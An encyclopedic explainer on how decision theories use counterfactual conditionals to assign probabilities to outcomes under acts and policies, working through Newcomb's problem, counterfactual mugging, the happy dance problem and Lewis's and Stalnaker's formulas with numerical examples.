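# Counterfactual conditionals in decision theory and the probability of an outcome under a policy

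## What the probability of an outcome under a policy is

Decision theory studies how someone ought to choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. The usual method is to list the options, estimate how probable each result would be under each option, weight each probability by how good the result is, and take the option with the highest total. Almost all decision theorists accept this outline, according to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online explainer. They disagree about the probabilities. Nobody observes what the rejected options would have led to, and competing theories assign those results different probabilities.

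Many of these theories express the relevant probability with a counterfactual conditional, a sentence of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case". The probability of an outcome under a policy is then the probability that the outcome would result if the chooser adopted the policy.

### The quantity and the rule

An act is one thing someone does on one occasion. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the chooser might make. Taking an umbrella this morning is an act, while "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy. An outcome, written o, is a result described fully enough to settle everything the chooser cares about, and its utility U(o) is a number for how good it is by the chooser's own standards. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A decision procedure is the program or function whose output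 is the chosen act or policy. For software, it is the source code, or the part of it that makes the choice. People have something comparable in their heads, though nobody can write it down.

Philosophers write "if A were the case, B would be the case" as A □→ B, a notation due to David Lewis. (Robert Stalnaker's older notation is A > B.) So P(π □→ o) is the chooser's credence, while still deliberating, that o would result if π were the choice. The expected utility of a policy is

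EU(π) = Σ P(π □→ o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and the rule is to choose the π for which this sum is largest.

The probabilities have to depend on the option, or following the rule leads to bad choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. He treats the result as settled, although studying would make passing more likely. In the notation above, P(study □→ pass) is higher than P(not study □→ pass), and if the difference is large enough to outweigh the effort, studying has the higher expected utility.

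The sum is a proper average only if the numbers P(π □→ o) for a given π add up to 1. They do if the chooser is certain that exactly one of the sentences "if π were the choice, o would result" is true. This assumption is questionable, because for a coin that nobody tosses, perhaps neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true.

### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

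The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice, put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this.

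Nozick's problem requires only that the predictor be reliable, but the calculations here assume a specific mechanism. The chooser is a program, and the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of that program on the situation the chooser will later face, which is what "simulation" means from here on. The forecast matches the choice 99% of the time. In the other 1%, a fault unrelated to the option chosen makes the forecast wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses a similar predictor in its examples, a researcher who obtains an artificial agent's source code and can work out from it what the agent will do. The paper also notes that the predictor does not have to be perfect, and describes a version with 90% accuracy that raises the same difficulty.

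Suppose that the chooser starts out with credence 0.5 in each option. The credences over the four possible combinations are then as follows.

| Choice | Opaque box | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | 0.495 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Empty | 0.005 | $0 |
| Two boxes | Full | 0.005 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes | Empty | 0.495 | $1,000 |

We take utility to equal dollars. The chooser can make only one observation, seeing the two boxes, so a policy amounts to a single act.

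The expected utilities depend on two unknown probabilities, x = P(one-box □→ full) and y = P(two-box □→ full). One-boxing has expected utility 1,000,000x. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 with probability y and $1,000 with probability 1 − y, so its expected utility is 1,000,000y + 1,000. One-boxing is therefore better exactly when x − y is more than 0.001, so even a slight dependence of the million on the choice would justify leaving the $1,000 behind. If the million does not depend on the choice at all, then x = y and two-boxing is better by $1,000, however likely the box is to be full.

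The table records how strongly the chooser expects choice and contents to go together. It does not contain x and y, and it does not determine what the contents would be if the choice were different.

### Which "if" belongs in the formula

The distinction that decision theorists need here shows up in a pair of English sentences:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

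The sentence with "didn't" is an indicative conditional, and it is true because somebody killed Kennedy, so if it was not Oswald, it was someone else. The sentence with "hadn't" is a counterfactual, and as far as anyone knows it is false, because Oswald acted alone. We evaluate the indicative by supposing we have learned that Oswald is actually innocent and fitting that to everything else known about that day, whereas we evaluate the counterfactual by working out how things would have gone without his shot.

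Philosophers usually credit the pair of conditionals to Ernest Adams, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* records that his own 1970 sentences were about whether Kennedy would be alive today. Adams also denied that conditionals are true or false, so anyone who holds his view would need to explain what a credence in a conditional is a credence in.

The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the "if" part need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and who offers this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. Allowing the "if" part to be true suits decision theory well, because a chooser has to evaluate every option in the same way, including the one he or she will end up taking.

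One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem rely on different kinds of conditional. Lewis observed in 1981, in a passage that Fusco quotes in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (2024), that one-boxers find an indicative convincing: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers, including Lewis, rely on a counterfactual: if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both. The two camps can agree on every fact about the boxes and the predictor and still disagree about which conditional should guide the choice.

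A common proposal, which Fusco lists as Stalnaker's Thesis, equates the probability of the indicative with the conditional probability of o given π. This is P(o | π) = P(o and π) / P(π), provided that P(π) is not zero. From the table, P(full | one-box) = 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99, and P(full | two-box) = 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01.

These ratios measure evidence. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Evidential and causal decision theory differ on whether a chooser should count such evidence in favour of an option. Evidential decision theory uses P(o | π) in the sum, while causal decision theory, in its best-known form, uses P(π □→ o).

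The material conditional "if A then B", a simpler "if" found in logic textbooks, means only "either not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. It cannot simply replace □→ in the formula. The chooser's credence in "either I don't take two boxes, or the opaque box is full" is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, and their credence in "either I don't take two boxes, or the opaque box is empty" is 0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995. These add up to 1.5 because every one-boxing case counts towards both. As the chooser becomes more certain of one-boxing, both credences approach 1, and two-boxing appears to guarantee every outcome at once.

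Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, still defends using the material conditional to model choice. In his main example, Bob is in a cold Italian bathroom with an unlabelled tap on the left and a tap marked "c" on the right. He thinks "c" means cold, but it stands for *caldo*, hot. Bob believes two material conditionals, that if he turns the left tap he gets hot water and that if he turns the right tap he gets cold. Neither is trivial for him, since he considers it possible that he will turn either tap. Bonanno requires in general that choosers consider every available act possible while deliberating. The worlds in which the chooser does not perform an act then cause no problem, because the useful information is in the chooser's beliefs about the worlds in which the act is performed. This works well for Bob, whose beliefs about the plumbing have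 no connection with which tap he turns. With probabilities, though, considering only the worlds where the act occurs is very close to using P(o | π), so the method does not by itself determine how to treat a correlation like the one in Newcomb's problem.

### Where the formula comes from

Stalnaker put counterfactuals into the expected-utility formula in a letter to Lewis dated 21 May 1972 (*Letter to David Lewis*, Stalnaker 1980). He first noted that for a fixed A that is not absurd, the numbers P(A > B) form a probability distribution. He suggested that this is the distribution to use in deliberation, where the chooser compares what will happen given one act with what would happen given another. An act can be evidence for a good state of affairs without contributing to it, but he wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act.

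He had just come across Newcomb's problem, and he thought that taking both boxes was the only rational choice as long as there was no backwards causation. His formula gave that answer. He accepted the odd-looking consequence that a chooser who takes both boxes should then bet against finding the million, while a chooser who takes one box should bet on finding it. He saw this as no reason to regret taking both, because a different act would have changed only the fair betting odds, not the contents of the box.

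Stalnaker added that the formula lets a single principle cover cases that mix causal and non-causal connections. He imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who finds two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition to cancer goes together with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The conditional probability of cancer given smoking reflects both explanations, but the probability of "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" should reflect the difference smoking makes only to the extent that the man believes the causal explanation.

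Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they distinguished two quantities, V and U. V uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of an act would be. U uses the probabilities of counterfactuals and measures how effectively the act achieves the chooser's goals. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

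The formula supports taking both boxes only with the further premise that the opaque box would hold the same amount whichever option the chooser took, so that x = y. Most people find that premise natural if the predictor judged the chooser's character from a conversation last week, but it is harder to assess if the predictor runs the chooser's program.

### One program, two runs

Suppose the program in fact returns "take both boxes". The predictor's copy returned the same thing yesterday, no fault occurred, and the opaque box is empty. What would have happened if the program had returned "take one box"?

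One answer holds yesterday's events fixed. The simulation had finished and the box was already empty, so the chooser would have left with nothing. But then the same program, given the same input, returned different results yesterday and today. The other answer keeps the two runs in agreement. If the program had returned "take one box" today, the copy would have returned it yesterday too, and the opaque box would have been full. This supposition changes something that was over before the chooser began to deliberate, although no signal travelled back in time. The first supposition makes x and y equal, while the second makes x 0.99 and y 0.01, including the 1% of faults. One-boxing is better if x exceeds y by more than 0.001, so the advice depends entirely on which supposition is right.

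In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek distinguishes causal decision theory from functional decision theory, a newer rival, by what the chooser supposes. Under causal decision theory, the chooser considers what would happen if they acted differently. Under functional decision theory, they consider what would happen if their decision algorithm had a different output, and the predictor's forecast may also depend on that output.

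Both answers face the further difficulty that a deterministic program returns exactly one result on a given input. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to construct a situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something it does not do, and in 2014 they wrote that no satisfactory theory of this existed.

To get from this puzzle to values for x and y, a decision theorist has to settle several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The first is what the options are, since π may stand for a single act or for a rule covering every observation. The second is what □→ means and how to derive a credence in the conditional from credences about the world. One way is imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the nearest world where the supposition holds. The third is what to hold fixed, which could be the past up to the act or subjunctive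 dependence, the tie between two processes that compute the same function. These answers define what to compute, and the candidate methods for computing it are intervention (setting a variable in a causal model and cutting its links to its causes), proof, conditioning and learning from repeated play. The simulating predictor is best left until last, because a chooser who knows that a copy of its program has been running somewhere may also have to ask which of the two runs it is.

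## Choosing between acts and policies as the options

Whether the options are acts or policies matters only when more than one observation is possible. The chooser can then wait for the observation, update all credences on it, and score the available acts. Alternatively, the chooser can score whole policies by the credences held before any observation, pick the best policy, and do whatever it assigns to the actual observation. Decision theorists call the second method policy selection, and they call theories that use it "updateless".

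Usually both methods lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that the policy has no effect on how likely each observation x is, and that what follows x depends only on the act the chooser performs after x. The expected utility of a policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × V(x, π(x)), summed over all observations x,

where π(x) is the act that π assigns to x, and V(x, a) is the expected utility of doing a after seeing x. Each observation has its own term, so the best policy takes the best act in every term, and a chooser who waited would do the same. Someone deciding about an umbrella loses nothing by looking at the sky first.

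The methods can disagree when someone else responds to what the chooser would do in a situation that may never arise. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, updateless theories suit problems where the payoff depends on what the chooser would do after any possible observation. Theories that update suit the narrower class where the payoff depends only on what the chooser does after the observations they actually make.

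### Cases where the two methods disagree

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the chooser for $100. On heads, it pays the chooser $10,000, but only if it predicts that the chooser would have paid the $100 on tails. The chooser hears about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when it is too late to sign a contract that would force payment. As an act, paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. As a policy, paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is still worth $0. The payoff on heads depends on the act that the policy assigns to tails, even though the policy has no influence on the coin.

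The same structure can arise between two people with no special powers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they consider equivalent. Alice draws a card, which is high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. (Bob's own penalties make it best for him to state his true belief.) If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob's probability is 50%. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is 50 cents under that policy and 25 cents if she never shows a card.

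In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the policy also changes which observations the chooser is likely to make. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor runs the chooser's program on the input "both boxes are full" and puts in the million if the program leaves the $1,000 behind. As before, the forecast is right 99% of the time. A chooser who looks first will take both boxes whatever they contain, because that brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the large box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Causal and evidential decision theory agree here, since the choice is no longer evidence about a box the chooser can see into. There are four policies:

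| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the policy with the highest expected payoff is to leave the $1,000 when the other box is full and take it when that box is empty. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while always taking both boxes gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Someone who follows the first policy gives up $1,000 when they see a full box, but people with that policy see a full box 99 times in 100.

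The best policy depends on which input the predictor gives the program. Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* recommends leaving the small box even when the large one is empty. A reader objected that if the predictor forecasts only the response to a full box, a chooser who sees an empty one should take both, as the table shows. If the predictor instead ran the program on the input "the large box is empty", the best policy would be to leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty and take both boxes when it is full, for an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990.

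In counterfactual blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent does better with a policy that makes an observation unlikely. A researcher who can predict an artificial trading agent from its source code has written a virus that will crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the release, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so an agent that updates on the release will pay, and the researcher can foresee this. An agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. Refusing can still be better if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes. If the researcher always attacks agents that would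 pay and, with probability e, mistakenly attacks an agent that would refuse, refusing is better as long as 150e is less than 100, or e is below two thirds.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that selects policies can always choose the policy of acting as if it had updated, but an agent that updates cannot always act as if it had selected a policy. Policy selection therefore never does worse, judged by the agent's credences before updating, provided that the agent evaluates each policy correctly. They add that causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, even though it recommends paying once the virus is out. An agent that selects policies but evaluates them causally still pays in retro-blackmail, where the researcher works from the agent's original code.

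Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, found a case in which scoring acts one at a time fails even though nobody is predicting anything. Two copies of a program run separately. One receives the input "1" and the other "2", and each must output A or B. Each copy earns $10 if their letters differ and nothing otherwise. Both copies want to maximize their total earnings.

Suppose copy 1 scores its two acts. A pays off if copy 2 outputs B, and B pays off if copy 2 outputs A. The situation is symmetrical, so copy 1 has no reason to expect one more than the other, and its two acts come out equal. The same is true for copy 2. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies output A and earn nothing. Scoring the four policies avoids this:

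| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but breaking the tie alphabetically is now harmless, because both copies do the same calculation without using their own number and both arrive at "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy looks up what the policy assigns to its number only after that.

Dai's original theory scored each act separately, and he later revised it to optimise the whole policy. A comment on *UDT1.01* compares the original version to a player who acts as if their choice were independent of everyone else's, instead of teaming up with their alternate selves. The original version could still succeed if each copy were certain that the other would follow the plan "A on 1, B on 2", because copy 1 would then score A at $20 and B at $0. But those beliefs presuppose the plan, and scoring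 acts does not explain how the copies came to hold them.

A bad shared expectation can also sustain itself. In a game from the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. If each assumes the other will press button 1, pressing button 1 is the best act for both, so neither has a reason to try for the $200.

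### Supposing a policy

These comparisons took for granted that the chooser can suppose a policy and see what follows. A policy is a bundle of conditionals of the form "if I saw x, I would do y", one for each possible observation. They are counterfactuals, since most of the observations will never occur. P(π □→ o) therefore contains boxed arrows in two places. For the transparent boxes, the best policy is

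(full □→ leave the $1,000) and (empty □→ take both),

and another arrow leads from this whole conjunction to the outcome.

Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem* shows why the arrows inside the policy must be interpreted carefully. Demski credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant. An agent may or may not receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. M stands for getting the money and H for dancing. The agent's utilities and starting credences are as follows.

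| What happens | Utility | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0 | 0.5 |
| Money, no dance | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Money and dance | 900 | 0.4 |

Dancing has no effect on whether the money arrives, so the agent should plan not to dance. One way to evaluate a policy is to read it as a material conditional and condition on it. The policy of dancing becomes "either no money, or a dance". Conditioning on this rules out only the case of money without a dance, which leaves a credence of 0.9. The probability of money and a dance is then 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.444, and the expected utility is 0.444 × 900, or about $400. The policy of not dancing becomes "either no money, or no dance". Conditioning on this rules out only the case of money with a dance, which leaves 0.6. The probability of money without a dance is then 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.167, and the expected utility is $166.66.

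The agent would wrongly conclude that it should dance, because the cases without money satisfy both material conditionals and neither supposition eliminates them. The agent expected to dance, so supposing that it would not dance eliminates most of the cases with money and makes the money appear less likely.

An earlier proposal, *Conditioning on Conditionals*, avoids this by changing P(H | M) instead and leaving P(M) at 0.5. The agent sets P(H | M) to 1 to suppose the policy of dancing, and to 0 to suppose the policy of not dancing. Dancing is then worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, which is the right ranking. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, however, the same method keeps the probability of a full box fixed while the agent varies its response to a full box, so it recommends taking both boxes.

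No adjustment that uses only these credences can be right in both problems, because they don't distinguish a predictor from a coincidence. Suppose the pile of money appears because a predictor forecast that the agent would dance on seeing it. The agent should now dance, even though the credences for money and dancing could be the same as in the table. *Conditioning on Conditionals* considers applying its method at once to the real agent and to the copy inside the predictor, so that one copy's policy can affect what the other observes. This would require the agent to know in advance where all its copies are.

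*The Happy Dance Problem* instead adds the missing information by treating M □→ H as a claim about what the agent's code does on the input M, which is true or false even if the money never arrives. The cases without money then divide into those where M □→ H is true and those where it is false. Given that the money arrives, the agent has credence 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 that it dances. Since its code is independent of whether the money arrives, its credence in M □→ H given no money is also 0.8.

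| Money | What the code does on input M | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Dance | 0.4 | 900 |
| Yes | Not dance | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| No | Dance | 0.4 | 0 |
| No | Not dance | 0.1 | 0 |

Conditioning on M □→ H leaves two rows with probability 0.4 each, and conditioning on M □→ ¬H leaves two rows with probability 0.1 each. The money has probability 0.5 in both cases, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500. Supposing a policy now removes cases with and without money in the same proportion.

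The same procedure works for the transparent boxes if the credences reflect the predictor's accuracy. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two policies, "leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box, otherwise take both" and "always take both". The agent then has credence 0.495 in the first policy and a full box, 0.005 in the first policy and an empty box, 0.005 in the second policy and a full box, and 0.495 in the second policy and an empty box. Conditioning on each policy gives expected payoffs of $990,010 for the first and $11,000 for the second, as before.

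Demski acknowledges that this leaves a lot unexplained. The agent needs credences about how its policy is correlated with everything else, and he calls the counterfactuals "almost as mysterious" as a list of probabilities for everything given each policy. The procedure uses the boxed arrow only inside the policy and ordinary conditioning to get from the policy to the outcome, so Stalnaker's objection to treating good news as a reason to act applies here too.

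Policies can be options in a causal decision theory. Barnett's Oxford master's thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a theory of this kind, in which predictions and simulations of the chooser count as depending on the policy chosen. Barnett therefore has to explain what a policy is and when it comes into existence, since a policy can influence a prediction only if it exists before the prediction is made.

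A reader of *The Happy Dance Problem* questioned its starting credences, asking how the agent could expect to dance with credence 0.4 if, as an updateless agent, it never would. Demski replied that the material conditional still fails when the credences correctly describe the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it dances whenever it gets money. Supposing a policy of not dancing then rules out nearly all the cases with money, so dancing looks better and the agent dances. If it is almost certain that it will not dance, a similar calculation favours not dancing. Both expectations are self-confirming, and they are worth about $450 and $500 respectively. An agent could compare the two and adopt the better one, but it would have to ask which credences each policy would lead to. Demski points out that this is already a counterfactual, which the original credences do not contain.

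### Objections to choosing policies

The most direct objection to policy selection is that it requires people to ignore what they know. In counterfactual mugging, a chooser who sees the coin land tails knows that the $10,000 will never come and that paying will bring nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint about functional decision theory and transparent boxes. He writes that the chooser can see the million, but that under the theory this is irrelevant, and all that matters is what would be in the box under different assumptions about what the theory recommends.

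Both sides can agree that paying is the best policy and that refusing is the best act on tails. They disagree about whether the chooser should follow the best policy or perform the best act. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a post on Schwarz's website, supplies useful terms for this. A plan is rationally choosable if someone who could choose a plan in advance, and be sure of following it, could rationally choose that one. It is rationally implementable if, at each point of choice, the person could rationally do what the plan requires. For a causal decision theorist, paying on tails is choosable but not implementable. Defenders of policy selection regard this mismatch as a defect in causal decision theory, while their opponents can accept it as a consequence of learning how the coin landed.

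Some philosophers conclude that there is no real conflict, because one theory evaluates policies and the other evaluates acts. Demski argues against this reconciliation in *Coherent Care*. He treats a decision problem as something that takes in a decision procedure, may query it about situations that never arise, and produces a result. A procedure is good if its results are good on average, and by this standard a procedure that pays in counterfactual mugging is better than one that refuses. This argument is strong for anyone writing a program that will face such problems, but weaker against someone who has already seen the coin land tails, because that person declines to average over both sides of the coin. Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set some of them against others. Someone who would gladly have paid for a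 binding contract yesterday but refuses to pay today has decisions that conflict in this way.

A symmetrical version of the coin game makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the chooser would also have paid on the other side. Always paying therefore guarantees a net gain of $9,900, while always refusing yields nothing. A chooser who updates on the coin's result might still find a reason to pay, by treating payment now as evidence that they would also have paid on the other side. Asking for $100 on one side and $200 on the other weakens that inference, because the two situations no longer match exactly.

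Policy selection also depends on which earlier credences the chooser uses. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay the first. If the chooser knows that they are dealing with the original predictor but not how the coin landed, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. Suppose instead that the chooser has not yet met either predictor and has credence p that they will meet the second. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. At p = 0.5, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475. A chooser who settled on a policy with that credence and never updated would refuse even after meeting the original predictor. One commenter replied that meeting the original predictor alone is much more probable than meeting it while a second one watches from hiding. This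 makes the second predictor less important, but the chooser still has to decide which earlier stage's credences to use.

Going further back also requires more foresight. With two acts and n possible observations there are 2ⁿ policies, so ten observations give 1,024. More seriously, someone may observe things they had never thought of. Demski and Garrabrant write that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealised reasoner whose starting credences cover every possibility can do this, but a reasoner smaller than the world it lives in has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

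Choosing a policy at the very beginning does not solve the problem. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski considers a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. At first, its beliefs are too poor for it to recognise the relevant situations or decide how to respond to them. It has to learn something before choosing a policy, but the policy can no longer take into account in advance anything it has already updated on. In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers the need for a prior a real disadvantage, because causal and evidential decision theory require only the chooser's current state of mind. He suggests that choosers might keep their earlier credences alongside their present ones and revise the earlier ones when they think of a new possibility. Barnett accepts the refusal to update and argues that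 it becomes a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances, since others can count on the agent to do what it said it would.

### When utility depends on the options not taken

The expected-utility formula uses a separate set of probabilities for each option. This is enough if utility depends only on what the chosen option brings about, but some people also care about what another option would have brought about. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let the patient die under the usual treatment when the drug would have saved them. To apply this preference, the doctor needs credences about what would happen to the same patient under both treatments.

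*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) examines an example that Gelman and Mikhaeil raised against preferences that depend on counterfactual outcomes. Someone must play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. Choosing the 1/6 gun earns 1 point if the player survives and would have died with the 1/7 gun. Choosing the 1/7 gun earns half a point if the player survives and would have died with the 1/6 gun. If the results for the two guns are independent, the 1/6 gun has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the 1/7 gun has 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42. Maximizing the expected score therefore means choosing the more dangerous gun, which seems absurd.

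Koch and colleagues reply that in other cases with the same numbers, it can be reasonable to prefer the option with the lower success rate. In their example, a judge can release arrested people before trial, after which 5/6 are not rearrested, or impose cash bail, after which 6/7 are not rearrested. Under the independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to the harm the state causes by intervening than to the harm it prevents could reasonably prefer release.

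The recommendation depends on how each person's outcome under release relates to their outcome under bail. If instead everyone who would avoid rearrest after release would also avoid it under bail, the overall rates are still 5/6 and 6/7, but bail now causes no rearrests and prevents them for 1/42 of people. Release scores 0 and bail scores 1/84, so the same rule recommends bail. The judge therefore needs a credence in the conjunction "(release □→ no rearrest) and (bail □→ rearrest)", which separate credences in the two conditionals do not determine. Data do not settle it directly either, because nobody can observe the same person under both options.

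Critics had argued that such preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which someone's preferences among gambles amount to maximising expected utility. Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences satisfy the axioms if the gambles are over complete descriptions, which include what every option would have led to, but can violate them if the gambles are only over what actually happens. They also identify additive utility functions as the case in which separate probabilities are enough. Such a function is a sum of terms that each depend on the result of only one option, so its expected value depends only on each option's own probabilities.

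## From a counterfactual's truth conditions to its probability

The most direct way to find P(π □→ o) for an option π is to identify the possible worlds where "if π were the choice, o would result" is true and add up the chooser's credence in them. Below, A stands for the option, whether it is an act or a policy.

### Truth at the nearest worlds

Stalnaker and Lewis both evaluate a counterfactual by looking at worlds that resemble the actual one. For Stalnaker, A □→ B is true if B is true at the most similar, or "nearest", world where A is true. Lewis allows several worlds to tie for nearest, and requires B to be true at all of them. On both accounts every world is nearer to itself than any other world is, a condition called centering. So if A is in fact true, A □→ B is true exactly when B is.

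Stalnaker's account implies conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A □→ B or A □→ ¬B is true, because B is either true or false at the single nearest world. Lewis rejected the principle because of cases like a fair coin that nobody flips. As Fusco explains in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, the nearest world where it lands heads seems exactly as near as the nearest where it lands tails, but on Stalnaker's account one of them has to be nearer, for no reason. On Lewis's account they tie, so "if I had flipped it, it would have landed heads" and the same sentence with "tails" are both false.

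Stalnaker replies that similarity is vague and that there are several acceptable ways to break the tie. Each of them makes one of the two sentences true, so "heads or tails" is true on all of them, even though neither sentence alone is. This saves conditional excluded middle but not the expected-utility formula. Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the formula requires something stronger, which he calls counterfactual determinacy: for each option, at every world, there must be a particular outcome that would result.

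### Three formulas for expected utility

Gibbard and Harper's formula is the one the previous sections have used. Let V(X) be the average utility of the worlds where X is true, weighted by the chooser's credences given X. For an outcome, V(O) is simply its utility. Then

EU₁(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O), summed over all outcomes O.

Gallow shows how the formula goes wrong without determinacy. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so whoever takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose also that it is indeterminate how the coin would land, so that "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false at every world. The chooser then has credence 0 in each, and the expected utility of betting is 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0. Declining also has a value of 0, so the formula permits a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

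Lewis's formula uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full statement of how outcomes depend on the available acts, and exactly one is true at each world. The formula is

EU₂(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summed over all dependency hypotheses K.

In Newcomb's problem, a dependency hypothesis specifies what the opaque box would contain under each option, so there are four such hypotheses. The table gives the chooser's credence in each under each of the two suppositions described earlier: that the contents are fixed, and that the forecast follows the choice except in the 1% of cases with a fault.

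| If the chooser took one box | If the chooser took both | Credence if the contents are fixed | Credence if the forecast follows the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full | Empty | 0 | 0.99 |
| Empty | Full | 0 | 0.01 |
| Empty | Empty | 0.5 | 0 |

If the contents are fixed, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the forecast follows the choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The formula is the same in both cases, and the values differ only because the chooser divides credence among the hypotheses differently.

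Lewis's formula weights each hypothesis K by P(K), the chooser's credence in it before taking the act into account, whereas evidential decision theory uses P(K | A), the credence given the act A. When the box's contents are fixed, a chooser who one-boxes should be 99% confident that the box is full whichever act they choose, but Lewis's formula still gives that hypothesis a weight of 0.5.

Lewis handled the coin by using hypotheses that specify chances instead of outcomes. Nobody can tell how an unflipped coin would have landed, but if someone had flipped it, its chance of landing heads would have been one half. Given that hypothesis, the $100 bet is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50, so the chooser declines.

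Brian Skyrms used the same formula but avoided relying on unanalysed counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous in English. His hypotheses describe the factors outside the chooser's influence that are causally relevant to the outcome. They may be more detailed than Lewis's, but Gallow proves that the extra detail does not affect the result as long as each hypothesis, together with an act, fixes the chances, and the chooser's credences match those chances. Dividing K into finer hypotheses then splits the weight P(K) among cases that all have the same V.

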